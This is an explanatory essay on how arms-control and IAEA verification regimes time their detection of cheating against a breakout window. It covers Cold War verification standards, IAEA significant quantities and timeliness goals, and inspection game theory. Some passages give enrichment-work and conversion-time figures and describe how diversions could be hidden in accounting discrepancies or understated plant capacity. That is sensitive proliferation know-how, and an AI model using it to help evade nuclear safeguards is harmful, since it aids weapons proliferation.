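# Access and speed in arms-control verification: whether evidence of cheating arrives before a breakout

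## What does it mean for evidence to arrive in time?

Arms-control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, keep or test, and most include ways to check compliance, such as satellites, data exchanges, and inspections of factories and bases. These checks have a deadline, though treaties seldom state it. A state that cheats needs time to turn its violation into an advantage. Evidence that arrives after it has done so may settle who was to blame, but it is too late to prevent the advantage. Much of the argument over how good an inspection regime has to be is about this deadline, and an analysis in War on the Rocks raises it again for a possible agreement on AI.

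In arms control, *monitoring* means gathering data that bear on an obligation, and *verification* means judging whether a party is keeping the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level. In the United States, different people do the two jobs. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), when a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies will probably write a separate one on monitoring.

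The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied for data on *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors, used without entering the other side's territory. They later added data exchanges and on-site inspections (Podvig and Woolf, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, 2019). Inspectors' *access* is what they may enter, see, measure, sample, copy or record, and at what notice.

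A site is *declared* if the inspected state has reported it to the inspectorate, and *undeclared* otherwise. In a *breakout*, the violator moves fast, often openly and at known facilities, and counts on finishing before others can stop it. In a *sneak-out*, the violator works at hidden facilities and counts on nobody noticing. In both cases, the *breakout window* is the time from the start of the violation to the point at which others can no longer prevent or undo it.

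### From first signal to response

Suppose a state starts to cheat on day zero. Someone has to notice a first signal, such as odd traffic on a satellite image. Inspectors may then ask to go in, and may have to wait, often because the host has unrelated secrets to protect. Analysts work through whatever the inspectors bring out. An authority, which may be an international inspectorate or a single government, reaches a finding. Governments then decide what to do about it, and whatever they choose takes time to carry out. The time from day zero to a finding that others will act on is the *detection delay*. Deciding and acting make up the response time. Evidence arrives in time if

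detection delay + response time < breakout window.

Put differently, the window minus the detection delay leaves the *warning time*, and the warning time has to be longer than the response takes.

A hypothetical case shows why good access does not guarantee that evidence arrives in time. Two rival states have agreed to keep their warheads in monitored depots, away from their missiles. One begins to move warheads out and needs 90 days to arm enough missiles to overturn the military balance. The other can cancel the gain by dispersing its own forces, which takes 25 days once it decides to do so.

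Under one version of the treaty, inspectors may enter every building at the depot, open every container and interview the staff, but only after 30 days' notice. A satellite detects the traffic on day 20, the inspectors enter on day 50, and after two weeks of analysis they report exactly how many warheads are missing. Nobody disputes the report, and the government decides within ten days, but its forces finish dispersing nine days too late.

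The other version has no inspections. The same satellite detects the same traffic, a later pass shows handling equipment at the missile bases, and on day 32 the analysts report a probable violation. They have no warhead count and may have mistaken an exercise for a violation. The government debates for 20 days instead of ten and still finishes with 13 days to spare.

| Event | Full access, 30 days' notice | Satellites only |
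|---|---|---|
| First signal | day 20 | day 20 |
| Inspectors enter | day 50 | never |
| Finding | day 64 | day 32 |
| Government decides | day 74 | day 52 |
| Response complete | day 99 | day 77 |
| Breakout window closes | day 90 | day 90 |

Under the first treaty, the evidence would have arrived in time, with a day to spare, if the notice had been ten days shorter. The second treaty works only because the government was willing to act on a probability. The detection delay ends when there is evidence on which others will act, and suspicion alone is not enough, so the delay would have run past day 90 if the government had insisted on an inspector's count. It also helps that dispersal takes few resources and is easy to reverse, since few governments would bomb a depot on the same evidence.

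When warning comes depends on how the violator cheats. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* excludes open diversion of nuclear material from its analysis of hidden stocks, on the grounds that such a diversion gives timely warning by itself. Open diversion does give an early signal, but whether that leaves enough time to respond depends on how fast the violator can finish a weapon.

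The first sign of a hidden stockpile is hard to detect. Analysts can recognise purpose-built storage bunkers in satellite images, but a cheating state could use an ordinary warehouse, and the National Academies estimate that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. Radiation from nuclear material can be detected from about 100 metres away at most, and shielding blocks it easily. The surest way to find such a site is through someone who knows about it and talks, but inspectors cannot control when that happens.

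Analysis can be slow even when the object is in plain view. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article critical of the SALT agreements (the US–Soviet strategic arms limits of the 1970s), reported that the United States needed more than two years to establish the characteristics of one Soviet missile, the SS-19. That was before the Soviet Union began large-scale encryption of the signals its missiles sent during tests. The article also described a problem that more time would not solve. SALT II let the volume of a new missile grow by five per cent, but American estimates of the existing volumes were reportedly uncertain by about ten per cent.

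Politics also affects timing. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not direct a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission in 1983 and reported its finding publicly in 1984. The Soviet Union defended the installation as a space-tracking radar before finally admitting the violation. This process was slow, but Podvig and Woolf judge the radar's military significance questionable because it was unsuitable for managing a missile defence. On that reading, the delay had little military consequence.

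### Iklé's question

The early debate on inspection focused on the chance of catching a violator. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), thought this was half the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He took the argument to a wider public in *After Detection—What?* (1961), a *Foreign Affairs* article written with a nuclear test ban in mind. He wrote there that a government that is almost certain of being caught may still cheat if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

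Iklé went through the possible reactions to a detected violation and found most of them weak, as Roberts (2001) recounts in full in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. International outrage fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions may restrain a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country may not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that has already happened. Among military reactions, Iklé distinguished *restorative* measures, which return the balance to what it would have been without the treaty, from measures that go further and punish. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent, because a violator gains if undetected and only returns to where he started if caught. Punishment promised to deter more, because the violator could end up worse off in the long run, but the punishing country must spend more on defence and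 risk a sharper arms competition.

The inequality therefore applies to restorative measures, which must take effect before the violator can use its advantage. Punishment can come later, because a state that is sure it will suffer for years can be deterred even if no response could arrive before the window closes. But a violator that succeeds may become too powerful to punish. A state that has just acquired nuclear weapons is much better able to "discourage" a reaction than it was a month earlier, so early evidence still matters, at least for weapons of that kind.

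Iklé was writing about a confrontation between two blocs, where the injured party was easy to identify. Forty years later, Roberts observed that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states had shown little interest in doing the same with Iraq. He also thought that allies had grown sceptical of American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Both problems delay the response to a finding, and better sensors would not obviously shorten that delay.

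### Adequate and effective verification

American officials made timeliness part of the policy standard they called *adequate* verification. President Nixon used the phrase in his instructions to the SALT delegation, and in 1977 Congress wrote it into the law that governed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" as less ambiguous. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says the working definition in the Nixon, Ford and Carter years was that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. Because the aim was never absolute assurance, verification experts avoided the word "verifiability"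 and graded adequacy by levels of confidence from high to very low, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained.

Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended SALT II with what he called a double bind. He argued that any cheating large enough to matter would be detected while there was still time to act, and that anything small enough to escape notice would not matter. The argument is good on its own terms, but as SIPRI points out, it assumes that both sides already hold so many weapons that only a very large effort, which is hard to hide, could upset the balance. The argument is weaker without those arsenals. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, notes the common objection that in a disarmed world a handful of hidden weapons would bring enormous advantages over adversaries who had none.

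Not everyone accepted that small violations were tolerable. A "legalistic" school, in the classification SIPRI reports, held that minor breaches show whether a party is acting in good faith and may be tests of the other side's resolve. Monitors who must catch every minor breach have to examine everything more closely, so they raise more false alarms. Another group distrusted verification altogether. Its favourite maxim was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The maxim is true by definition, but as a standard it requires proof that no violation exists anywhere, which no monitoring system can supply.

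The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first ACDA director, said that the United States would no longer confine itself to limits that satellites could check, and would seek provisions that reduced ambiguous situations as well as giving timely notice of real threats. The new standard therefore kept the old test of timely warning and added to it. During the Senate's debate on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, a text in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* explained effective verification in nearly the same words used in the 1970s, saying that if the other side exceeds the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States wants to detect the violation "in time to respond as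 necessary".

Podvig and Woolf illustrate this standard with the 1988 testimony of Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control. Nitze's claim to the senators was somewhat looser than the standard. He had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without a real prospect that the United States would get some indication of it. An indication is a first signal, and several stages still separate it from a response. Nitze did have a reason to think there would be time for those stages. According to a press report of his testimony, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he conceded that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles but said that its confidence in them would steadily decline without flight tests. If a hidden force loses value with age, the other side has longer to find it. William Colby,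 a former director of the CIA, made the same argument to the committee, saying that the Soviet Union could hide a few weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Critics answered that the record already refuted all this. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed the Krasnoyarsk radar and a new Soviet missile, the SS-25, as militarily significant violations that verification had failed to deter. On the radar, this flatly contradicts Podvig and Woolf, although the two sides disagree only about how much it mattered, not about what the Soviet Union built.

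### How much delay is tolerable

That disagreement is hard to remove, because the standard includes terms that no instrument can measure. ACDA's guidance said that adequacy depends on how friendly or hostile the parties are, the risk that a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and the political benefits of the treaty. Even where engineers can calculate a probability of detection, as they can for underground nuclear tests, somebody has to decide what figure is enough, and governments can disagree about that without either making a technical mistake. SIPRI contrasts a government that demands a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret test with one that thinks 30 per cent would deter a violator.

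When the United States lost some of its means of monitoring Soviet missiles before the signing of SALT II, Brown estimated that it would need about a year to regain enough of them to verify the treaty. He suggested, according to The New York Times, that the gap would not be decisive, because the main task was to establish the characteristics of new or modified missiles. Presumably he was relying on the years it takes to develop and test one. A senator who expected the Soviet Union to exploit the year could accept every fact in Brown's account and still vote against the treaty. Some who argued this way had other motives. The preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985) remarks that disputes over verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. But accepting a weak regime is also risky. The Foreign Service Journal warned that a government that wrongly believes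 a threat has gone will neglect other ways of dealing with it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has set numerical goals for how soon it should detect a diversion. Fetter declined to offer any such number for a world without nuclear weapons. He could not say whether one illegal weapon or a hundred would be a significant violation, or whether a day or a year of warning would be timely, because the answer depends on what else protects the parties. Strong defences would make a small hidden force less useful and so permit a lower standard of verification. Some analysts propose that states keep the ability to reassemble their own arsenals within weeks, which would let them respond to a violation much faster. But a cheat could also rearm faster, and inspectors would have to find the violation among facilities that every party was entitled to keep.

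## How do nuclear inspectors turn a breakout time into an inspection schedule?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can quantify how quickly it needs to detect cheating because its inspectors track a single ingredient. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are slow and expensive to make. Inspectors who know how much material a state holds, and in what form, can estimate how soon the state could turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. They can then try to visit often enough to notice missing material in time.

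Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235. Most plants use gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in *cascades*, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium counts as low-enriched below 20 per cent and highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent.

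In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium makes up about one per cent of the *spent fuel* that an ordinary power reactor discharges. This fuel is dangerously radioactive, so technicians have to work behind heavy shielding to dissolve it and chemically separate out the plutonium, a step called *reprocessing*.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA *safeguards*, a system of accounts and inspections, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The model agreement for these states gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism*, stress the final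 phrase because it means the IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. Inspectors can report missing material if the state cannot explain the loss, which can shorten the detection delay considerably.

The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant". The IAEA left that to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which proposed figures in 1977. The IAEA still uses those figures, though critics have objected to them for decades.

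### From kilograms to inspection dates

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing. The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so 25 kg is the amount contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

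The *conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal components for a weapon. The estimates assume a worst case in which the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, perhaps on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They leave out the time to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

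The IAEA used these estimates to derive its *timeliness goals*, the longest that a diversion of each material should go undetected. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, the goals are one month, three months and one year, and they are used to set the frequency of inspections. The table combines the three sets of numbers and adds the number of visits each goal implies if inspectors come at regular intervals.

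| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month | 12 |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks | one month | 12 |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | three months | 4 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year | 1 |
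| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | one year | 1 |

The last column is based on the worst case, in which a state removes plutonium an hour after the inspectors leave and can hide the loss until they next check the stock. A goal of detecting a loss within one month therefore requires a check every month. These interim visits are meant to catch an *abrupt* diversion, in which a whole significant quantity is taken at once. A state might instead choose a *protracted* diversion and take a little at a time. To catch that, inspectors rely on a periodic stocktaking, in which the operator measures everything in the plant and the inspectors compare the result with the books.

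The material also determines how likely inspectors must be to detect a diversion. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Agency's rules for declared sites set this chance at 20, 50 or 90 per cent, with the higher figures for material that a state could use directly in a weapon. Instruments can do some of the monitoring between visits. At the end of 2013 the Agency had 278 cameras and radiation monitors sending data to headquarters from 123 facilities.

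The safeguards agreements also limit how often inspectors may visit, based on a site's holdings in *effective kilograms*. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, and enriched uranium counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A site that neither holds nor handles more than five effective kilograms in a year gets at most one routine inspection a year, whatever the timeliness goal. The resulting gap is limited, because five effective kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment weigh 125 kg and contain 25 kg of uranium-235, which is exactly one significant quantity. At higher enrichments, the same allowance contains less uranium-235. Five kilograms of plutonium also fall short of the 8 kg threshold. But several such sites could together hold enough for a weapon.

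For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly inspection limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of the effective kilograms, with a minimum of 450. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 600 person-days of inspection a year, more than enough for monthly visits.

### How much enrichment is left to do

The conversion times treat all uranium below 20 per cent enrichment alike, although a state that starts with material at 19 per cent is much closer to a weapon than one that starts with ore. Analysts measure the remaining enrichment effort in *separative work units* (SWU), which they can calculate with two formulas.

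An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of product and a mass T of leftover *tails*, which still contain some uranium-235. Write x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears,

F / P = (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails), and T = F − P.

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(x_product) + T·V(x_tails) − F·V(x_feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

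V, the *value function*, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so the formula measures how much better sorted the uranium is when it leaves the plant than when it entered. V is chosen so that a machine that separates the isotopes only slightly adds the same value per day whatever mixture passes through it. Inspectors can divide the work by a plant's capacity to get a time only because V has this property.

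One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is 27.8 kg. A state that starts from natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, and leaves tails at 0.3 per cent needs 6,062 kg of feed and about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) to produce it. If the state starts from uranium at 60 per cent, the level at which Iran built up a stockpile, and leaves tails at 20 per cent, it needs 48.6 kg of feed and about 62 SWU.

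Most of the difference arises because uranium at 60 per cent has already had nearly all its uranium-238 removed. The rest comes from the choice of tails. A commercial operator extracts more uranium-235 from the feed to save money, while a state in a hurry can leave a lot of it behind. To convert work into days, the table applies the formulas to a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the analyst Marvin Miller on a hypothetical secret plant of this size, which would need 1,000 centrifuges of the Pakistani P2 type at 5 SWU each, occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts.

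| Starting material | Tails | Feed needed | Work | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | 391 days |
| 5% | 0.3% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 113 days |
| 20% | 0.3% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 37 days |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days |

A plant ten times the size would need a tenth of the time. More than two thirds of the work goes into the first step, enriching natural uranium to make reactor fuel. The treaty allows this step, and a state can do it in full view of the inspectors.

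The figures in the last column, which public debate often calls "breakout time", cover only enrichment and assume that the plant runs at full capacity from the first day. The operators may first have to rearrange the cascades. After that, Miller estimates that a centrifuge plant takes hours to reach full production, compared with months for the older gaseous diffusion plants. Once the uranium is enriched, the state still has to turn the gas into metal and shape it, which the IAEA estimates takes one to three weeks. This extends the 4.5 days in the bottom row to about 12 to 26 days. The state then needs more time to assemble the weapon, and to build the rest of its components if it has not already done so.

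There is still a case for treating the end of enrichment as the deadline. As metal, 27.8 kg of uranium takes up about a litre and a half. Once it has been moved from a known plant to an unknown workshop, outsiders may be unable to find it, so the chance to stop the breakout may in practice end well before anyone has a bomb.

### Are the quantities too large and the goals too slow?

Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the IAEA has most of these numbers wrong. He and his colleagues proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. They estimate that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton yield from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. If they are right, all the enrichment times would shrink in proportion, and the 113 days from reactor fuel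 would become 14.

But the factor of eight depends heavily on that designer. For a state with low technical capability that wants a 20-kiloton weapon, the NRDC's figures are 6 kg of plutonium and 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, compared with the IAEA's 8 kg and 25 kg. Processing losses would narrow that gap. The IAEA's quantities look roughly right, or a little high, for a beginner's first bomb and much too high for a state with access to a good design. Cochran was writing soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology out of Pakistan, so he had reason to worry about states that could get a good design.

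The figure for low-enriched uranium is harder to defend. Cochran notes that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent, which is one significant quantity by the low-enriched standard, would yield about 80 kg at 93.5 per cent, which is three significant quantities by the highly enriched standard. The table above shows the same problem, since 530 kg of uranium at 5 per cent is enough for a weapon but contains only 26.5 kg of uranium-235. A state could therefore divert about a third of the low-enriched threshold and still have enough material for a weapon by the IAEA's own count.

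Cochran is less critical of the conversion times. He checked the shortest one, 7 to 10 days for metal, against the history of Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He estimated that Oak Ridge had not enriched enough uranium for the bomb before about 14 July 1945. Shipment to Los Alamos took about two days, and the last parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made the final components in nine days or less. Little Boy also needed more than a significant quantity of uranium and had several separate parts, whereas a modern implosion design would need only one or two parts. He thought the upper limit of three weeks for compounds was too long, because a small shielded laboratory could convert enough plutonium for several weapons into metal in a few days.

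Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling. If a state can finish its metal parts in ten days and inspectors return after thirty, they may find the loss almost three weeks too late. Unpredictable visits would help, but the average delay could still exceed the conversion time. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

He also makes the opposite complaint, that both the conversion time and the goal are far too short for diplomacy to have any effect. There would not even be time for IAEA staff to report to the Agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council. If conversion takes ten days and the response takes a month, even weekly inspections would not leave enough time to respond. Only a faster response or a smaller stock of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium would solve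 the problem.

Spent fuel gives inspectors more time if the state has nowhere to reprocess it. Operators normally let power-reactor fuel cool for 180 days or longer before reprocessing. The Manhattan Project waited only 32 to 50 days before processing its first production fuel, which had spent less time in the reactor, and had plutonium within a week of starting. A state without a reprocessing plant could try to build a crude one in secret. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that estimated construction would take four to six months, and that the plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium a week after start-up and about 5 kg a day after that.

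A state may be able to divert plutonium from a declared reprocessing plant instead of building a secret one. Operators cannot measure the plutonium in dissolved fuel exactly, and Cochran puts the usual discrepancy between recorded and measured stock at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so the discrepancy amounts to 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. In the largest commercial plants it is ten times greater, and a state could hide the diversion of a significant quantity in about a month. Carlson and his co-authors, who have worked inside the safeguards system, agree that accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year at large reprocessing plants, which they say is why the IAEA and several governments developed special guidelines for them. The NPPP (2014),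 a research project on proliferation at the University of Texas, doubted that the IAEA could achieve timely detection even at the few fuel-cycle plants then in existence.

Enrichment plants had a similar weakness when Cochran wrote. Inspectors could detect highly enriched uranium from particles on surfaces near the centrifuges, but they could not verify a plant's capacity. An operator who understated capacity could run undeclared uranium through the machines after the monthly visit and send the extra product to a secret plant. The secret plant would then have to do less than a third of the enrichment work, as the table shows.

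The IAEA's defence is that critics mistake the purpose of the numbers. Its advisory group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, and Cochran himself records that the Agency accepted them on those terms. The numbers also leave some margin because they assume the worst case, a state that has secretly built and tested everything except the nuclear core. Very few states have done this, and for the rest the real conversion time is much longer than the times in the table.

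This is a fair answer for most states, but it is weakest for a state that has made those preparations, where a month's delay would matter most. From the 1980s the IAEA used the goals to grade its own work as well as to plan inspections, and, according to Carlson and colleagues, it told the Board in its annual implementation report how far inspections had attained them. A good grade meant that inspectors had kept to the schedule, but it did not establish that they would have found a diversion before the metal was ready.

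### A schedule for each state

The original system required the same inspections for a tonne of spent fuel in every state, whether Canada or Iraq, because the IAEA assumed that it could not rule out hidden plants anywhere. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme with no obvious link to its declared sites. Counting declared material would not have exposed the programme, however often inspectors did it.

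The IAEA responded by also looking for undeclared activity, aided by a 1997 *additional protocol* under which states provide more information and access. If a state has such a protocol in force, and the Agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the *broader conclusion* that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then apply longer timeliness goals there, because converting the material for weapons would take longer. A three-month goal for spent fuel makes sense if the state may already have a hidden reprocessing plant. Without one, the state would first have to build a plant, which alone would add four to six months by the Oak Ridge estimate. If the conclusion is mistaken, the IAEA could relax inspections in a state that has a hidden plant. It reviews each conclusion every year.

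Under a *state-level approach*, IAEA analysts map the plausible *acquisition paths* by which a particular state could obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. In one IAEA example, a state diverts uranium from a declared conversion plant, makes it into targets at a secret site, irradiates the targets in a declared research reactor, and extracts the plutonium at another secret site. The Agency aims to detect each of the four steps, prioritizes these objectives, and chooses how often and how thoroughly to inspect for each. Inspectors at the reactor may thus catch a diversion that was missed on an earlier visit to the conversion plant.

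The 2001 glossary defined *detection time* as the maximum time allowed between a diversion and its detection, which was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. The deadline now depends on what else the state would have to do, so two states with identical stocks can have different schedules. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) observe that several safeguards terms have similarly acquired more than one meaning, depending on the type of agreement and how the IAEA applies it.

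Some governments were uneasy about this and asked for clarification in 2013. The IAEA replied that it would consider only six factors, such as the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its material accounting and its cooperation with inspectors, and that political considerations were not among them. The path analysis also involves no judgement about a state's intentions. American officials in the Cold War, by contrast, considered the other side's hostility when deciding how much verification was adequate. An international inspectorate can hardly do the same, because it has to treat its members equally, even if that means spending effort on states that nobody suspects.

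The old timetable is still in use. By 2014 the IAEA had tailored approaches for 53 states, all with the broader conclusion. For states without an additional protocol, it intended to keep the existing rules as the primary basis for inspections at declared sites, with some flexibility. Carlson et al. still described the transition as incomplete in 2020.

Outsiders now find it harder to tell how well this works. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington research institute, criticised the Agency's annual implementation report for no longer showing whether inspectors had met minimum goals for quantity and timeliness in states with the broader conclusion. The guidelines still required inspectors to meet those goals. From 2010 the report also stopped giving figures for the verification of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials with the shortest conversion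 times.

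## How should inspections be timed, and when is the evidence strong enough to raise an alarm?

A monthly timeliness goal determines how many times a year inspectors visit a plant, but not on which days. If the dates are fixed, a state can start cheating just after a visit and go undetected for the full interval until the next one.

The alternative is to come at random. Suppose inspectors make r visits a year on average, at times that nobody can predict from earlier visits, and each visit has a chance p of finding a violation that is under way. Visits that would find it then occur at an average rate of rp a year, and the chance that none of them falls within a window of W years is exp(−rpW). So

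chance of detection within W = 1 − exp(−rpW).

With 12 visits a year and p = 0.9, rp is 10.8. For a seven-day window, the exponent is 0.21 and the chance of detection is about 19 per cent. The table compares this with the chance of detection when visits are exactly a month apart and the violator starts just after one of them.

| Window | Fixed monthly visits | Random visits, 12 a year on average |
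|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 19% |
| 30 days | 0% | 59% |
| 31 days | 90% | 60% |
| 61 days | 99% | 84% |
| One year | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Random visits work better than a fixed schedule against a violator who needs less than a month to break out, but worse against one who needs longer, because they sometimes leave a long gap. The average delay before detection is about 34 days either way, but random timing makes some detections earlier and others later.

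Because r and p matter only through their product, inspectors can make up for limited access by visiting more often. Thirty-six quick visits that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding the violation do as well as twelve thorough ones at 90 per cent. But this assumes that each visit is an independent chance. If inspectors miss a violation because it is in a room they may not enter, they will miss it again next month, and extra visits will not help. Even with thorough visits, inspectors would need about 133 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation within seven days.

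### When the violator can count the visits

A state that sees inspectors come and go can adjust its plans, and the inspectors can allow for that. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) treats this as a game in which the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic signals under a test ban. In the version restated in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector has m visits to spread over n periods, and the other side may violate once, in any period it chooses. A visit in the same period always catches the violation, but a later visit never does. The inspector gains a point for catching a violation, loses one for missing it, and scores zero if there is no violation. The other side's score is the inspector's with the sign reversed.

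Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, and the state gains one point for an undetected violation and loses one if caught. If the inspector visits in the first month, the state can safely violate in the second. If he doesn't, he will certainly visit in the second, and a state that has waited has lost its chance. Let x be the probability that he visits in the first month. A state that waits gains x on average, and a state that violates at once gains (1 − x) − x. The inspector does best by making these equal, so x is one third, and the state gains a third of a point on average either way.

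For longer games, von Stengel gives the chance of a visit in the current period as

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty for a caught violation divided by the reward for a successful one. Dresher set b at 1. With that value and six visits for twelve months, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of 41 per cent. This is below half because an unused visit still restrains the other side. Penalties can replace visits to some extent. In the two-month game, raising b from 1 to 9 cuts the state's expected gain from a third to an eleventh.

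The inspector may do better by announcing the odds of an inspection, though not the dates, and committing to them. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced this idea in the 1960s, and von Stengel shows that the other side then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. In the two-month game, the chance of an undetected violation falls from four ninths to one third, and the chance of a caught violation falls from one ninth to zero. The second change is an improvement only if the inspector prefers no violation to catching one. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the players as a customs officer and a smuggler, and customs officers may well differ from arms inspectors in this preference.

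A known annual quota of visits is a weakness because nothing restrains the violator once the visits run out. An inspectorate can avoid this by fixing only the average number of visits, as in the random schedule above.

Inspections must also be reliable enough to deter cheating. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) extends Dresher's game to visits that can miss a violation. In this model, the state is certain to violate at some point in the game unless a visit's chance of detecting a violation exceeds gain / (gain + penalty), where the gain is from undetected cheating and the penalty is for being caught. If the penalty only equals the gain, that chance must be more than half.

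### When every day counts the same

In Dresher's game, the violator either beats a deadline or fails. Avenhaus and Krieger call this a *critical time* game and contrast it with *playing for time*, in which the violator gains a little more each day the violation goes undetected. They find both ideas in the IAEA's objective, which combines timely detection with deterrence "by the risk of early detection."

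Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, analysed the second kind of game. A year begins and ends with a full stocktaking that cannot miss, and inspectors make k shorter visits in between, each with a chance β of missing a violation. The operator of the plant sees each visit and can start a violation straight after it. He gains in proportion to the delay before detection and pays a fixed penalty when caught. A false alarm costs both sides something. If there are no false alarms, the best the inspectors can do is to hold the average delay to

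T / (1 + k(1 − β)),

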